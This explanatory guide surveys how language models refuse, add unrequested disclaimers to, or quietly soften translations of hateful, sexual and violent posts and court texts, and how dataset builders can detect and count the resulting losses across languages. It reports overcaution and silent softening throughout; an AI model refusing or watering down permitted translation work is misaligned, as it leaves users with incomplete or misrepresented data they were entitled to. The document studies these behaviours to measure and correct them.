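A stricter filter can cause gaps in data about mental health crises. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) tested how models label 600 items on this topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 14 of them (2.3%), while most of the other proprietary models labelled every one. The share blocked could be different for translation.

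### Slang and dialect

Slang rarely triggers a refusal by itself. It mostly appears to because slangy posts are more likely to be about sex, violence or drugs, or to contain slurs. The tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* all came from a collection of African American English, and many used its grammar and slang, yet Gemini 3 Flash translated more than 99.9% of them.

Comparing the datasets of Nishimwe and colleagues roughly separates the effect of slang on refusals from that of explicit content. The RoCS-MT dataset is full of abbreviations and misspellings, but its creators had filtered out explicit or potentially triggering content. Even with the added style guidelines, Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 4% of RoCS-MT posts. The highest refusal rate Nishimwe and colleagues reported, 8%, came from two datasets without that filter. Refusal rates for football tweets, which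 are informal but mostly harmless, also stayed at or below 4%.

Dialect may slightly raise the chance of refusal in a model that already refuses often. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared models' responses to tweets in African American English and in standard English. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of prompts with African American English and 39% of those with standard English. After the researchers fine-tuned it to treat the two alike, the rates fell to about 5.5% and 2.9%. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost no prompts in either variety.

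These gaps are much smaller than the differences between topics. The survivor interviews also contained a lot of African American English, which the researchers list along with explicit language as a cause of refusals. But the same interviews were full of violence and slurs, so they can't show how much the dialect contributed.

Slang can directly cause a failure when the model doesn't recognise it as language. In the WMT data, Llama 3 declined to translate the post "lfg $sqqq" because it didn't seem to be a meaningful English phrase. The post is a trader's cheer ("let's fucking go") followed by the ticker symbol of a fund that bets against the Nasdaq. This leaves a gap in the dataset whether or not it counts as a refusal, which depends on the definition. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), a benchmark built around Swiss courts, excludes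 cases where the input is too short or garbled.

Figures of speech can also mislead a model. Nishimwe and colleagues give the example of somebody joking that they nearly killed themselves after a boring football match, where a model might soften "killed" to "harmed". A model could make the same mistake with "His parties are killing me", from the invented post about the neighbour.

A dataset builder can therefore predict refusals mostly from what a post is about rather than from its slang. Slangy posts still need an extra check for mistranslation, which was 15 times as common as refusal in the Korean data, even though Park and colleagues checked only a quarter of the posts for it.

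### Why the rates differ so much

The share of texts that models leave untranslated ranges from under 0.1% to over 20%. The lowest figure comes from *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026), where Gemini's filters blocked four test sentences for political content.

| Texts | Model | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences, north-eastern Indian languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 of 21,599 (0.02%) |
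| Tweets in African American English | Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 17,495 (0.06%) |
| Korean posts related to suicide | GPT-4 | 2 of 452 (0.4%) |
| English and French social media posts | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 3% |
| Memoir, German version | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 328 of 1,699 (19%) |
| Memoir, Ottoman original | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 174 of 755 (23%) |

Differences between the texts explain part of this range. A memoir of war, captivity and love affairs has more sensitive passages than a general test set, and Mixtral's results show how much the choice of dataset can matter.

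Refusals also depend on the model and its training. GPT-4 translated nearly everything in the WMT data, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused. *Translate, then Detect* fine-tuned Llama 3 for translation and found that it then refused toxic text less often in every language tested.

Filter settings probably also explain some of the low refusal rates in 2026. Gemini's adjustable filters were on for the memoir translation but are off by default in recent models.

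Refusal rates have also changed over the years. *HealMed* (2026) gave several models medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash none. The models were asked to answer the questions, not translate them, but every model got the same ones, so the difference in rates isn't due to the material.

Nobody seems to have done the same for translation, for example by running the memoir through a 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 23% to 0.06% comes from better models and how much from looser filters or milder texts. Newer models don't always refuse less. In June 2026, the filter on Claude Fable 5 diverted almost half of a set of health questions to an older model.

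Gemini 3 Flash appears to be the newest model with a published refusal rate for translation. For a model released in late 2026, a builder will have to run a small pilot, and the result will depend heavily on which posts they choose. In the invented dataset, the model leaves 1.38% of all posts untranslated. A pilot of 100 randomly chosen posts would contain no untranslated posts about one time in four, and the builder might conclude that there was no problem. A pilot of 100 hateful posts would contain about 20 untranslated ones.

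As a rule of thumb, if the pilot finds no refusals in *n* randomly chosen posts from a class, the true refusal rate for that class is probably below 3/*n*. With 100 hateful posts, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or 15 of the 500. With 300 posts, it could be as high as 1%, or five of the 500.

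## Whether the same sentences are refused in every language

A pilot in French shows roughly how many posts a French translation will lose, but not whether a Finnish translation will lose the same ones. The overlap matters for a parallel corpus, which needs every item in every language. If the model refuses the same 100 hateful posts in every language, the corpus loses only those 100 however many languages it covers, but if the model refuses a different 100 in each, every added language removes more posts.

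Refusals probably overlap a great deal between languages, though not completely, and how much they overlap depends on the model. Some of the difference between two languages is chance, because a model can refuse a text once and translate it the next time.

### Why overlap is likely

When a researcher translates an English dataset into several languages, the requests for a given post may differ by a single word, such as "Czech" instead of "Polish". A model that refuses usually does so in its opening words, before it has written anything in the target language, so its refusal is based on almost the same input for each language. The same is true of a filter that checks the prompt. A filter that checks the finished translation gets a different text for each language, so its decisions can vary more.

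Research on how models work internally also points towards overlap between languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied 14 languages and found that the internal signal preceding a refusal is largely shared between them. But *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a model tested in English and five Indian languages refused harmful content unevenly, even though it detected that content in much the same way in all six. This is apparently because the model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in later ones.

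The clearest item-by-item evidence is a side result of a study of mixed-language prompts. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) made nine versions of each harmful English request, with each of two parts in English, Chinese or Spanish. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether each version kept the original meaning. Claude returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 versions.

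Those failures fell on only 16 of the 245 requests. Ten got an empty reply for all nine versions, and six for some versions. If the empty replies had been scattered at random, about 95 requests would have had at least one. Most of the failures (105 of 117) concerned chemical or biological topics, which suggests a safety filter. The task resembled translation in one important way, since Claude had to compare every version with the same English original, but it wasn't translation.

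Whether refusals are consistent across languages depends on the model. Briakou and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused fairly consistently across target languages, while Mistral Large, Phi-3 Medium and Command R+ were more likely to refuse in one language pair and translate in another. Changing the source language doesn't necessarily change what a model refuses. Tekgürler reports that Gemini blocked similar kinds of content in Osman Agha's memoir whether the source text was in Ottoman or German.

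### The Swiss court benchmark

The most detailed evidence on languages comes from Switzerland, where the Federal Supreme Court runs LLMs on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Staff who know the languages can check these drafts. The court's criminal cases often describe sexual and violent offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse these texts or add warnings to them. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (June 2026) measures how often this happens.

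The researchers collected more than 15,000 public documents from the court's criminal division. They kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648. Three LLMs then compared these in pairs to rank them by severity, and the 100 most severe became the benchmark. Of these, 89% involve sexual content or minors and 11% physical violence.

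The original passages were in German (71) or French (29). The researchers used Grok 4.3 to translate them so that all 100 existed in German, French, Italian and English. They chose Grok because most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages.

Each of the 400 versions appears in six translation requests and seven summary requests, for a total of 5,200 prompts. Five models answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness. Three other LLMs labelled each answer, and the majority label was used. The labellers agreed almost perfectly on refusals and somewhat less on disclaimers.

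These are the results for translation:

| Model | Refused | Added a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma and Qwen refused at the same rate, but Gemma added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals alone would miss. Qwen's result also shows that a model can translate such passages without refusing, even when they describe serious sexual offences.

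The rates varied with the language that the model had to write:

| | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss, refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3, disclaimers | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus, disclaimers | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4, disclaimers | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

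Llama refused seven times as often when translating into French as into German. The two rates cover slightly different requests, because texts aren't translated into their own language. But with the content and input held fixed, the odds of refusal were still more than seven times higher for French.

French wasn't the most affected language for every model. For gpt-oss, Italian had the highest refusal rate, and the gaps between languages were much smaller. Apertus and Gemma added by far the most disclaimers in English. The researchers suspect that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages, which gives each model its own pattern. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

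Llama's German and French refusals can overlap only partly. Even if Llama also refused to translate into French every passage that it refused to translate into German, those passages would make up only about a seventh of its French refusals (1.9 ÷ 13.6 = 14%). For gpt-oss, the French and Italian refusal rates are similar, but the refused passages could be nearly identical or mostly different. The benchmark reports a refusal rate for each language but not how many passages a model refused in more than one, so the actual overlap is unknown for both models.

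### The language of the instruction

The benchmark also varied the language of the instruction, so a request to translate a German passage into French could be written in either language. Both models that often refused did so more when the instruction was in the source language than when it was in the target language. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for gpt-oss.

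Odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers, so these ratios don't convert directly into percentages. If a model refused 5% of passages when instructed in the target language, then when instructed in the source language it would refuse about 8% at Llama's ratio and about 12% at gpt-oss's. This is the benchmark's most reliable language effect, because only the language of the instruction changes, not the passage or the requested translation.

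Someone translating an English dataset will probably write the instruction in English, which is the condition that led to more refusals. A pilot can easily test instructions in both English and the target language. However, writing the instruction in each target language makes the requests for the same post differ more from one language to the next, so the refusals may overlap less.

Zhou and colleagues found a related effect with harmful requests. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 percentage points depending on whether the Spanish part of the prompt was the instruction ("Write a script") or the harmful content. For GPT-5.4 mini, similar changes shifted the rate by less than two points.

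Refusals can differ greatly between languages when the whole prompt changes language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutrally worded prompts, many of them about ethnic groups, in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Translation from English changes less of the prompt, because the English text is always included.

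System prompts, which give a model its general instructions, can also affect refusals unevenly. In a test on part of the benchmark, one sentence identifying the Swiss court halved Llama 3.3's refusals. But in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a supreme-court prefix made smaller models refuse more. The effect on Apertus was much weaker in German than in French.

The Swiss rates shouldn't be used to predict rates for other datasets. The researchers picked the most severe passages, and they warn that even the court's ordinary work would produce different rates. Three quarters of the versions are machine translations, which may be milder or harsher than the originals, and none of the originals are in Italian or English. This weakens comparisons between source languages, but it matters less for the instruction effect, where both requests contain the same version of the passage.

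### How much is chance

In *MultiSlav*, the English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish, but a filter blocked its translation into Czech, a closely related language. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 each translated 997 sentences from the Flores-101 test set in 20 directions between English, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovene. The paper doesn't specify which model's Czech translation was blocked.

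The filter may have been stricter with the Czech wording, or the Czech request might have succeeded on a second try. A single attempt in each language isn't enough to tell which. The total number of failures also doesn't show how common such cases were. GPT-3.5's 109 empty responses could have come from as few as six sentences that failed in nearly every translation direction, or from as many as 109 that failed once each.

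The Swiss benchmark's three runs show that chance plays a substantial part. The researchers counted how often each combination of prompt and model led to a refusal or a disclaimer:

| Runs with a refusal or disclaimer | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 81.1% |
| One of three | 8.2% |
| Two of three | 4.7% |
| All three | 6.0% |

More prompts failed only once than failed every time. The researchers calculated that 27% of the variation in the results came from differences between runs of the same prompt, and the rest came from lasting differences between the prompts and models.

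The overlap between repeated runs in the same table is a useful baseline for comparing languages. In an average run, 11.9% of the combinations led to a refusal or disclaimer, and in an average pair of runs, 7.6% did so both times. A second run of identical requests therefore repeated only about 64% of the first run's problems. If two runs in French agree only this often, we shouldn't expect a French run and a Finnish run to agree more often. However, the 64% combines refusals with disclaimers across five models, so the figure for refusals by one model could be quite different.

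Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness but doesn't fully remove it. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request five times at each temperature. An LLM labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. At a temperature of 0.7, between 11% and 20% of the requests received different labels across runs, depending on the model. At zero, 5% to 12% still did. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware and labelling mistakes by the LLM probably caused some of this remaining variation. The percentages may not apply to translation, since these were requests for harmful help, but they show why one run at temperature zero isn't a perfect measurement.

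Filters can also be inconsistent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the filter on Moonshot's Kimi K3 blocked a prompt made of encyclopedia text ten times in a row, although the identical prompt had passed twice before. The researchers counted a prompt as blocked after one block, but as passing only after three passes in a row. Gemini failed to translate 363 sentences from the German version of Osman Agha's memoir on the first attempt, but translated 36 of them when Tekgürler asked again.

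### Measuring the overlap

To measure the overlap between two languages, a researcher lists the untranslated items in each, then divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one.

Suppose the model leaves 100 of the 500 hateful posts untranslated in French and 100 in Finnish, and 70 of these posts are untranslated in both languages. Then 130 posts are untranslated in at least one language, and the overlap is 70 ÷ 130, or 54%.

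That number is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If the two lists were unrelated, 20% of the 100 French refusals would also be missing in Finnish. That makes 20 shared posts out of 180, or 11%. In general, with *a* refusals in one language, *b* in the other and *N* items in total, the number of shared items expected by chance is *a* × *b* ÷ *N*.

The 70 shared posts are 50 more than chance would give, and complete agreement would give 80 more than chance. The overlap is therefore about 63% of the way from chance to complete agreement. When both languages have the same refusal rate, as here, this figure equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement.

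It is important to compare the overlap with chance separately for each class. If refusals within each class were independent between French and Finnish, the two lists would still share about 20 hateful posts. But a researcher who pooled all 10,000 posts, with 138 refusals in each language, would expect only about two shared posts by chance. The observed overlap would be about ten times the expected number because the model refuses hateful posts more often in both languages. The same problem can arise within a class if, for example, a few of the hateful posts are also sexual.

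Unequal refusal rates also limit how high the overlap can be. If the model refused 100 posts in French and only 14 in German, the overlap would be at most 14%, even if all 14 were also on the French list. The share of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one is more informative in that case. Here, chance alone would give a share of 20%, because the model refuses a fifth of the posts in French.

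The researcher should also translate the posts into one of the languages twice, to see how much of the disagreement is chance. If two French runs share 72 refusals and the French and Finnish runs share 70, most of the disagreement is chance and the choice of language makes little difference. If the two French runs share 95, the language matters a great deal.

A small pilot won't measure any of this precisely. With 100 hateful posts and a 20% refusal rate, each list of refused posts has about 20 entries, and two lists would share about four by chance. With 300 posts, each list has about 60 entries and two lists would share about 12 by chance, which makes overlap beyond chance easier to recognise.

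### What six languages cost

Suppose the researcher has the model translate the invented dataset into six languages and keeps only the posts it translated into all six. In each language, the model leaves 20% of the hateful posts and 0.4% of the others untranslated, as before.

If the model refuses the same posts in every language, the corpus loses 100 hateful posts and 38 others, no matter how many languages there are. If refusals are independent across languages, each hateful post has an 80% chance of being translated into any one language and a 26.2% chance (0.8⁶) of being translated into all six. The corpus then loses the other 73.8% of hateful posts, or about 369.

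| Target languages | Hateful posts lost, full overlap | Hateful posts lost, independent refusals | Other posts lost, full overlap | Other posts lost, independent refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 38 | 76 |
| 3 | 100 | 244 | 38 | 114 |
| 6 | 100 | 369 | 38 | 226 |

If refusals were independent across languages, only 131 of the 500 hateful posts would remain, along with more than 97% of the other posts. Hateful posts would fall from 5% of the dataset to 1.4%. If the same posts were refused in every language, hateful posts would still make up 4.1%.

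The real overlap is probably somewhere in between, but even a fairly high overlap can remove many posts from the corpus. Suppose the model refuses 80 of the hateful posts in every language, plus about 20 others at random each time. Any two languages would then share about 81 of their 100 refusals, which looks close to full overlap. But after six languages, the corpus would have lost about 187 hateful posts, because the random refusals would mostly fall on different posts each time.

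When refusal rates differ between languages, the highest rate sets the minimum loss. At Llama's rates in the Swiss benchmark, a similarly severe set translated into German, French and Italian would lose at least 13.6% of its passages, because that is the loss from French alone. If refusals in the three languages were independent, it would lose about 19%. French accounts for most of the loss in this case, so dropping French or using another model for it would help more than reducing refusals in German and Italian.

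In theory, a model could refuse entirely different posts in each language, which would be worse than independent refusals. Six different sets of 100 would be more than enough to remove the whole hateful class, but nothing in the evidence suggests that refusals follow this pattern.

A researcher can't calculate the loss across six languages from pairwise overlaps alone, because the same overlaps can produce different totals. Once the translations exist, the researcher can count the posts that are missing in at least one language. Before that, a pilot in all the planned languages gives a better estimate than a formula.

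Researchers do delete items across all languages. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,200 English sentences from a standard test set and dropped 99 (8%) that Llama 2 wouldn't or couldn't translate. Llama 2 then translated 1,000 of the remaining sentences into 26 languages, and GPT-4 translated the same 1,000 into 88. Using the same sentences made the comparison between the models fairer, but it meant that Llama 2's refusals also affected which sentences GPT-4 translated, even into the 62 or more languages where Llama 2 wasn't tested.

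Requiring a usable version in every language can also remove some topics almost entirely. Zhou and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that passed their automatic checks in all nine versions, which cut the set by 22%, from 245 to 190. The losses were very uneven. All 20 requests about harassment and 39 of the 40 about cybercrime survived, but only three of the 17 chemical and biological requests did, and none of the 28 about copyright. These requests were dropped because quality checks failed or were missing, not because a model refused to translate them. In a separate test, GPT-4o refused to translate only one of 300 harmful requests into Chinese. Even when a model rarely refuses, gaps in later steps can still leave the corpus incomplete.

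## How to find refusals in the output

To count these losses, a researcher first has to identify which outputs aren't translations. Translating 10,000 posts into six languages produces 60,000 outputs, which is too many to read. Researchers usually run quick checks on every output and slower ones only on those that look suspicious.

### Status codes and empty outputs

The easiest check is to save the status that the provider returns with each text, because a stop reason or block notice identifies a block directly. A researcher who saves only the text can't recover the status later.

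A script should also flag blank cells and placeholders such as "None" and "N/A", since a search for empty cells would miss the placeholders. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety filter whose developers translated its training data into 46 languages and removed outputs of this kind.

None of this finds the refusals that the model writes itself.

### Keywords

The next easiest method is to search the outputs for typical refusal phrases. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious fine-tuning, counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of six phrases, including "can't", "sorry" and "it is not".

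A rule this broad causes false alarms. If a French post translates into English as "Sorry, but I can't stand my new flatmate", the translation matches the rule twice. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) looks for its phrases only at the start of a response, which would avoid most of these false alarms, though not this one.

Short lists of phrases also miss refusals. Briakou and colleagues quote a refusal from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that begins "I apologize, but I don't feel comfortable translating that particular phrase". That opening contains none of the six *SLDR* phrases.

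*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 phrases against two people's labels for 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

Punctuation can cause a filter to miss refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models how to treat American and North Korean people in situations such as housing and work. Their filter at first found only 71 of the 91 refusals, because it looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the other 20 used a curly one. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so without them the refusal rate for North Korean prompts appeared to be only 1.15 times the rate for American ones, instead of 1.76 times.

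Searching for English refusal phrases is more reliable when the target language isn't English, because a correct Finnish translation rarely contains "I can't". A language identification program can also flag any output that is still in English. Refusals written in Finnish get past both checks. *HaloGuard* used an English filter that missed a Swahili refusal, which then entered the data with the label "harmless".

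A researcher can add Finnish phrases, but Finnish posts contain apologies too. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) suggests collecting the most common openings from a small sample of real refusals. A pilot on hateful posts would supply that sample. Ignoring a match when the source post contains the same phrase may also help.

A keyword filter can flag text that isn't a refusal even when it requires several matches. *CAT-Translate* used gpt-oss models to translate text between Japanese and English, including medical abstracts, and flagged outputs in which words such as "refuse", "sorry" and "censored" appeared multiple times. Many of these weren't refusals, perhaps partly because patients refuse treatment and survival studies call incomplete follow-up data "censored". *CAT-Translate* deleted all the flagged outputs because there were plenty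 of abstracts, but doing the same with only 500 hateful posts would lose too much data.

### Length

A refusal is often much shorter than the translation would have been. *CAT-Translate* kept a pair only if the Japanese text had between 0.5 and 2 times as many characters as the English, and this removed most of the refusals before the keyword filter ran. Other language pairs need different limits, which a researcher can set from a sample of good translations.

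The method works well for abstracts because they are long, but social media posts are often as short as a refusal. The invented post "My neighbour is a damn idiot and his parties are killing me" and the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't translate insults aimed at a person." each have 59 characters. Their length ratio is exactly 1, so no sensible limit on the ratio would catch the refusal.

### Similarity of meaning

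After the Swahili refusal, *HaloGuard* switched to comparing meanings. It used a multilingual model to embed each output and compared the result with the embeddings of 16 stock refusals, some not in English. It dropped any output whose similarity to at least one of them exceeded 0.72.

Refusals in various languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and real content scored between 0.40 and 0.61. The threshold lies in the wide gap between the two ranges, so it should also work for languages without a stock refusal of their own. But *HaloGuard* doesn't report how many outputs the ranges are based on, and the texts were requests to a chatbot. A forum post that says "Sorry, I can't help you with that" would presumably score like a refusal.

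Another option is to measure how similar each output is to its source. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated texts. A refusal should score much lower than a translation, though a refusal that describes the post ("I can't translate insults about your neighbour") may score higher than an unrelated text.

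Researchers can use this comparison to rule out some false alarms from the other methods, because a faithful translation of an apology is still similar to its source.

### Trained classifiers

A refusal classifier is a small model trained on examples of refusals and normal answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one such classifier, WildGuard, with phrase matching on responses to 450 prompts designed to be difficult. WildGuard's labels matched human labels for 96.3% of the responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching.

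These classifiers take little compute to run, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that they were trained on generic data and may miss the kinds of refusal that occur in a particular application. In that case, a researcher may have to train a new one.

In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) trained XLM-R, a small multilingual model, to tell refusals from answers. They used it while having LLMs rewrite toxic posts in German, French, Spanish and Russian without the toxicity. To make the training data, they took random user requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had two LLMs write both an answer and a refusal to them. They told the LLMs to refuse politely in a given language and give a reason related to the topic. The same method would work for translation, with source posts in place of the user requests.

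Accuracy can vary greatly between languages. *Translate, then Detect* used a classifier called Minos to find refusals among Llama 3.1 8B's translations of toxic posts into English. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted an output as a refusal only if Minos gave it a probability above 0.95. Annotators then checked a sample of the flagged outputs:

| Source language | Flagged outputs that were refusals |
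|---|---|
| Thai | 100% |
| German | 100% |
| Malayalam | 75% |
| Ukrainian | 70% |
| Levantine Arabic | 40% |

These figures show how often Minos's flags were correct (the precision), because the annotators looked only at outputs that Minos had flagged. The paper calls them true positive rates, a term that normally means the share of all refusals that a detector finds. The number of refusals Minos missed is unknown, even for Thai and German. The paper's text also describes the Ukrainian result as perfect, but its table gives 70%.

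The samples were also small. The annotators checked up to 5% of the flagged outputs for each dataset, with a minimum of ten. If one flag in four were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no wrong flags about 6% of the time. Even so, the Arabic result is a good reason to check flags by hand in each language before deleting anything.

### A language model as judge

The most expensive automatic method is to ask another LLM whether each output is a refusal. On the 200 responses in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94.0% of the time, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task 90.0%, and the keyword list 77.5%. The paper still uses the fine-tuned model, because about 20,000 GPT-4o calls would have cost too much.

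Combining methods reduces the number of outputs that a large model has to check. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PosIR, a test for search engines, and used a Qwen model to translate its English documents and queries into eight languages. They first flagged possible refusals with a list of phrases and a language identification program. They then used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to classify each flagged output as a refusal or not, based on its first 1,500 characters.

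A search of PosIR's translations found 2,249 refusals, including 1,378 in the Arabic data and 323 in the Korean. About 14 million of PosIR's 17.7 million records are translations, and the rest are English and Chinese originals, so the refusal rate among translations is 0.016% overall and about 0.08% for Arabic. Such low rates are plausible for general web and industry texts.

This design has a weakness, because refusals that the first stage misses never reach the judge. The first stage should therefore flag doubtful cases, since the judge can correct false alarms. It is also unclear whether the model refused more often in Arabic or the first stage just caught a larger share of its refusals there.

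LLM judges can be unreliable in some languages too. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers review 320 of an LLM judge's refusal labels in each of several Indian languages. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in most of them but only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so how reliable a judge appears can depend heavily on whether the sample includes a few confusing texts.

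Finally, the judge may also refuse. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) asked Llama 2 13B to rate translations of Chinese social media posts, and the model declined to rate 4.97% of them because the posts contained swear words. Newer models may do this less. But a script that looks only for the answer "yes" will count a judge's refusal as a "no" and miss any refusal by the translator. This is most likely to happen with the posts that the translator refused.

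### How many flags are false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when refusals are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the 138 untranslated posts in the invented dataset and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,862 good translations. It would flag about 131 untranslated posts and 99 good translations, so about 43% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
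| Untranslated and flagged | 95 | 36 | 131 |
| Translated but flagged | 4 | 95 | 99 |
| Untranslated but missed | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The detector flags 230 outputs, but 99 of them (43%) are good translations. Almost all of these false alarms are on non-hateful posts, because the dataset contains far more of them. Among the hateful posts, 96% of the flags are correct, compared with only 27% among the non-hateful posts. A researcher who counted every flag as a refusal would conclude that the model left 1.4% of the non-hateful posts untranslated, when the real figure is 0.4%.

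The same effect makes published precision figures misleading. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 93% of the keyword list's flags were correct, but nearly half of the responses in that test were refusals. The list wrongly flagged four of the other 106 responses, or 3.8%. With the same error rates, it would find 78 of the 138 failures in the invented dataset and raise about 370 false alarms, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

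The 230 flagged outputs are few enough to read. The researcher should also read some unflagged outputs, preferably from the hateful class, to look for missed refusals. A random sample of 100 from all the unflagged outputs has about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven missed failures, compared with about 76% for a sample of 100 unflagged hateful posts.

### Disclaimers and softened translations

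Most of these methods work because a refusal replaces the translation. They may miss a disclaimer added to a translation, because the output is still similar in meaning to the source. A length check may miss it too. If the model appends "Note: this message contains offensive language." to the French translation of the post about the neighbour, the output is about 1.7 times as long as the source, which *CAT-Translate*'s limits would allow.

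Disclaimers can be far more common than refusals, as with Gemma 4 in the Swiss court benchmark. Running language identification on each sentence instead of the whole output reveals disclaimers such as an English note at the end of a Finnish translation. An LLM judge can find disclaimers in the target language, but it has to read the whole output. A judge that reads only the first 1,500 characters, as in PosIR, could miss a note at the end of a long document.

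The judge also needs instructions suited to translation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), which studied responses to harmful requests, told its judge to count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and a response without the harmful details as a refusal. Those rules make sense for checking whether a model did something dangerous, but in a translated dataset they would count translations with disclaimers as good translations and softened translations as refusals. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for answers that begin with a disclaimer, and softened translations should have one too.

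Softened translations are the hardest to find because they are fluent, complete and in the right language. Nishimwe and colleagues distinguish omitting an offensive expression from censoring it, which means replacing it with a milder one. An omission may shorten the text, but censoring often changes only a word or two.

The *HaloGuard* developers had an LLM compare each translated harmful prompt with the English original and reject any translation that softened the request. In a test with Amharic, the LLM rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which left them without a test for softening in those languages.

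Skórski used a judge in a similar way for Polish, on about 200 posts from each of ten groups. The judge found minor problems, such as a softened tone or inconsistent slang, in 3.9% of the translations, and errors in 1.5%. For a group of posts from a hate speech dataset, the figures were 4.5% and 1.5%, so the translations of hateful posts weren't noticeably worse. But the error category combines refusals with grammar mistakes and reversed meanings, so it doesn't give a refusal rate. The judge and the translator were both Claude Sonnet models, so the judge might miss softening that it would have produced itself.

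A quicker test is to count offensive terms. Using a list of such terms in each language, the researcher flags every post that contains one in English but none in translation. Moskovskiy and colleagues used word lists to check that their models had removed the toxicity from 4,000 texts per language. The number of listed words fell from 2,089 to 27 in Spanish and from 4,467 to 14 in Russian, so a count can reveal heavy softening.

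The test depends on the quality of the lists, however. The German list had 247 words and found only 323 matches in 4,000 toxic texts, or about one for every 12 texts, and there was no list for French. Lists can also contain harmless words. Kashif and colleagues found that HurtLex, a list of hateful words, includes "can". Their software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so HurtLex flagged every refusal. A check for softening would have counted those refusals as translations that kept the offensive language.

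Back-translation helps a researcher who doesn't read the target language. The researcher translates each output back into English with a conventional system such as NLLB and compares the result with the original post. If "damn idiot" comes back as "tiresome", either the LLM or the back-translation softened the insult. A Finnish refusal comes back as an English one, so the researcher can find it with an English keyword list. However, conventional systems handle slang badly and sometimes add toxicity, and there seems to be no published test of how well the method detects softening.

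Back-translation and word lists are therefore best used to decide which outputs a speaker of the language should read first. In the invented dataset, the model returned translations for 400 hateful posts. A Finnish speaker who spent half a minute on each could compare them all with the originals in under four hours.

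## How to count refusals by class, and why minority classes lose most

Once someone has read the flagged outputs and identified the posts with no translation, the researcher can match those posts with their original labels. In a dataset about hate, abuse or self-harm, the class that loses the largest share of its posts will probably be one of the smallest.

### Why the rare label often draws refusals

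An LLM translator receives texts without their labels, but in many datasets the rare label marks the kind of content that developers train models to refuse. In HOCON34k, for example, the collection of German newspaper reader comments used in *Digital Guardians* (2025), professional moderators and other experts labelled 5,231 of 34,223 comments (15.3%) as hate speech.

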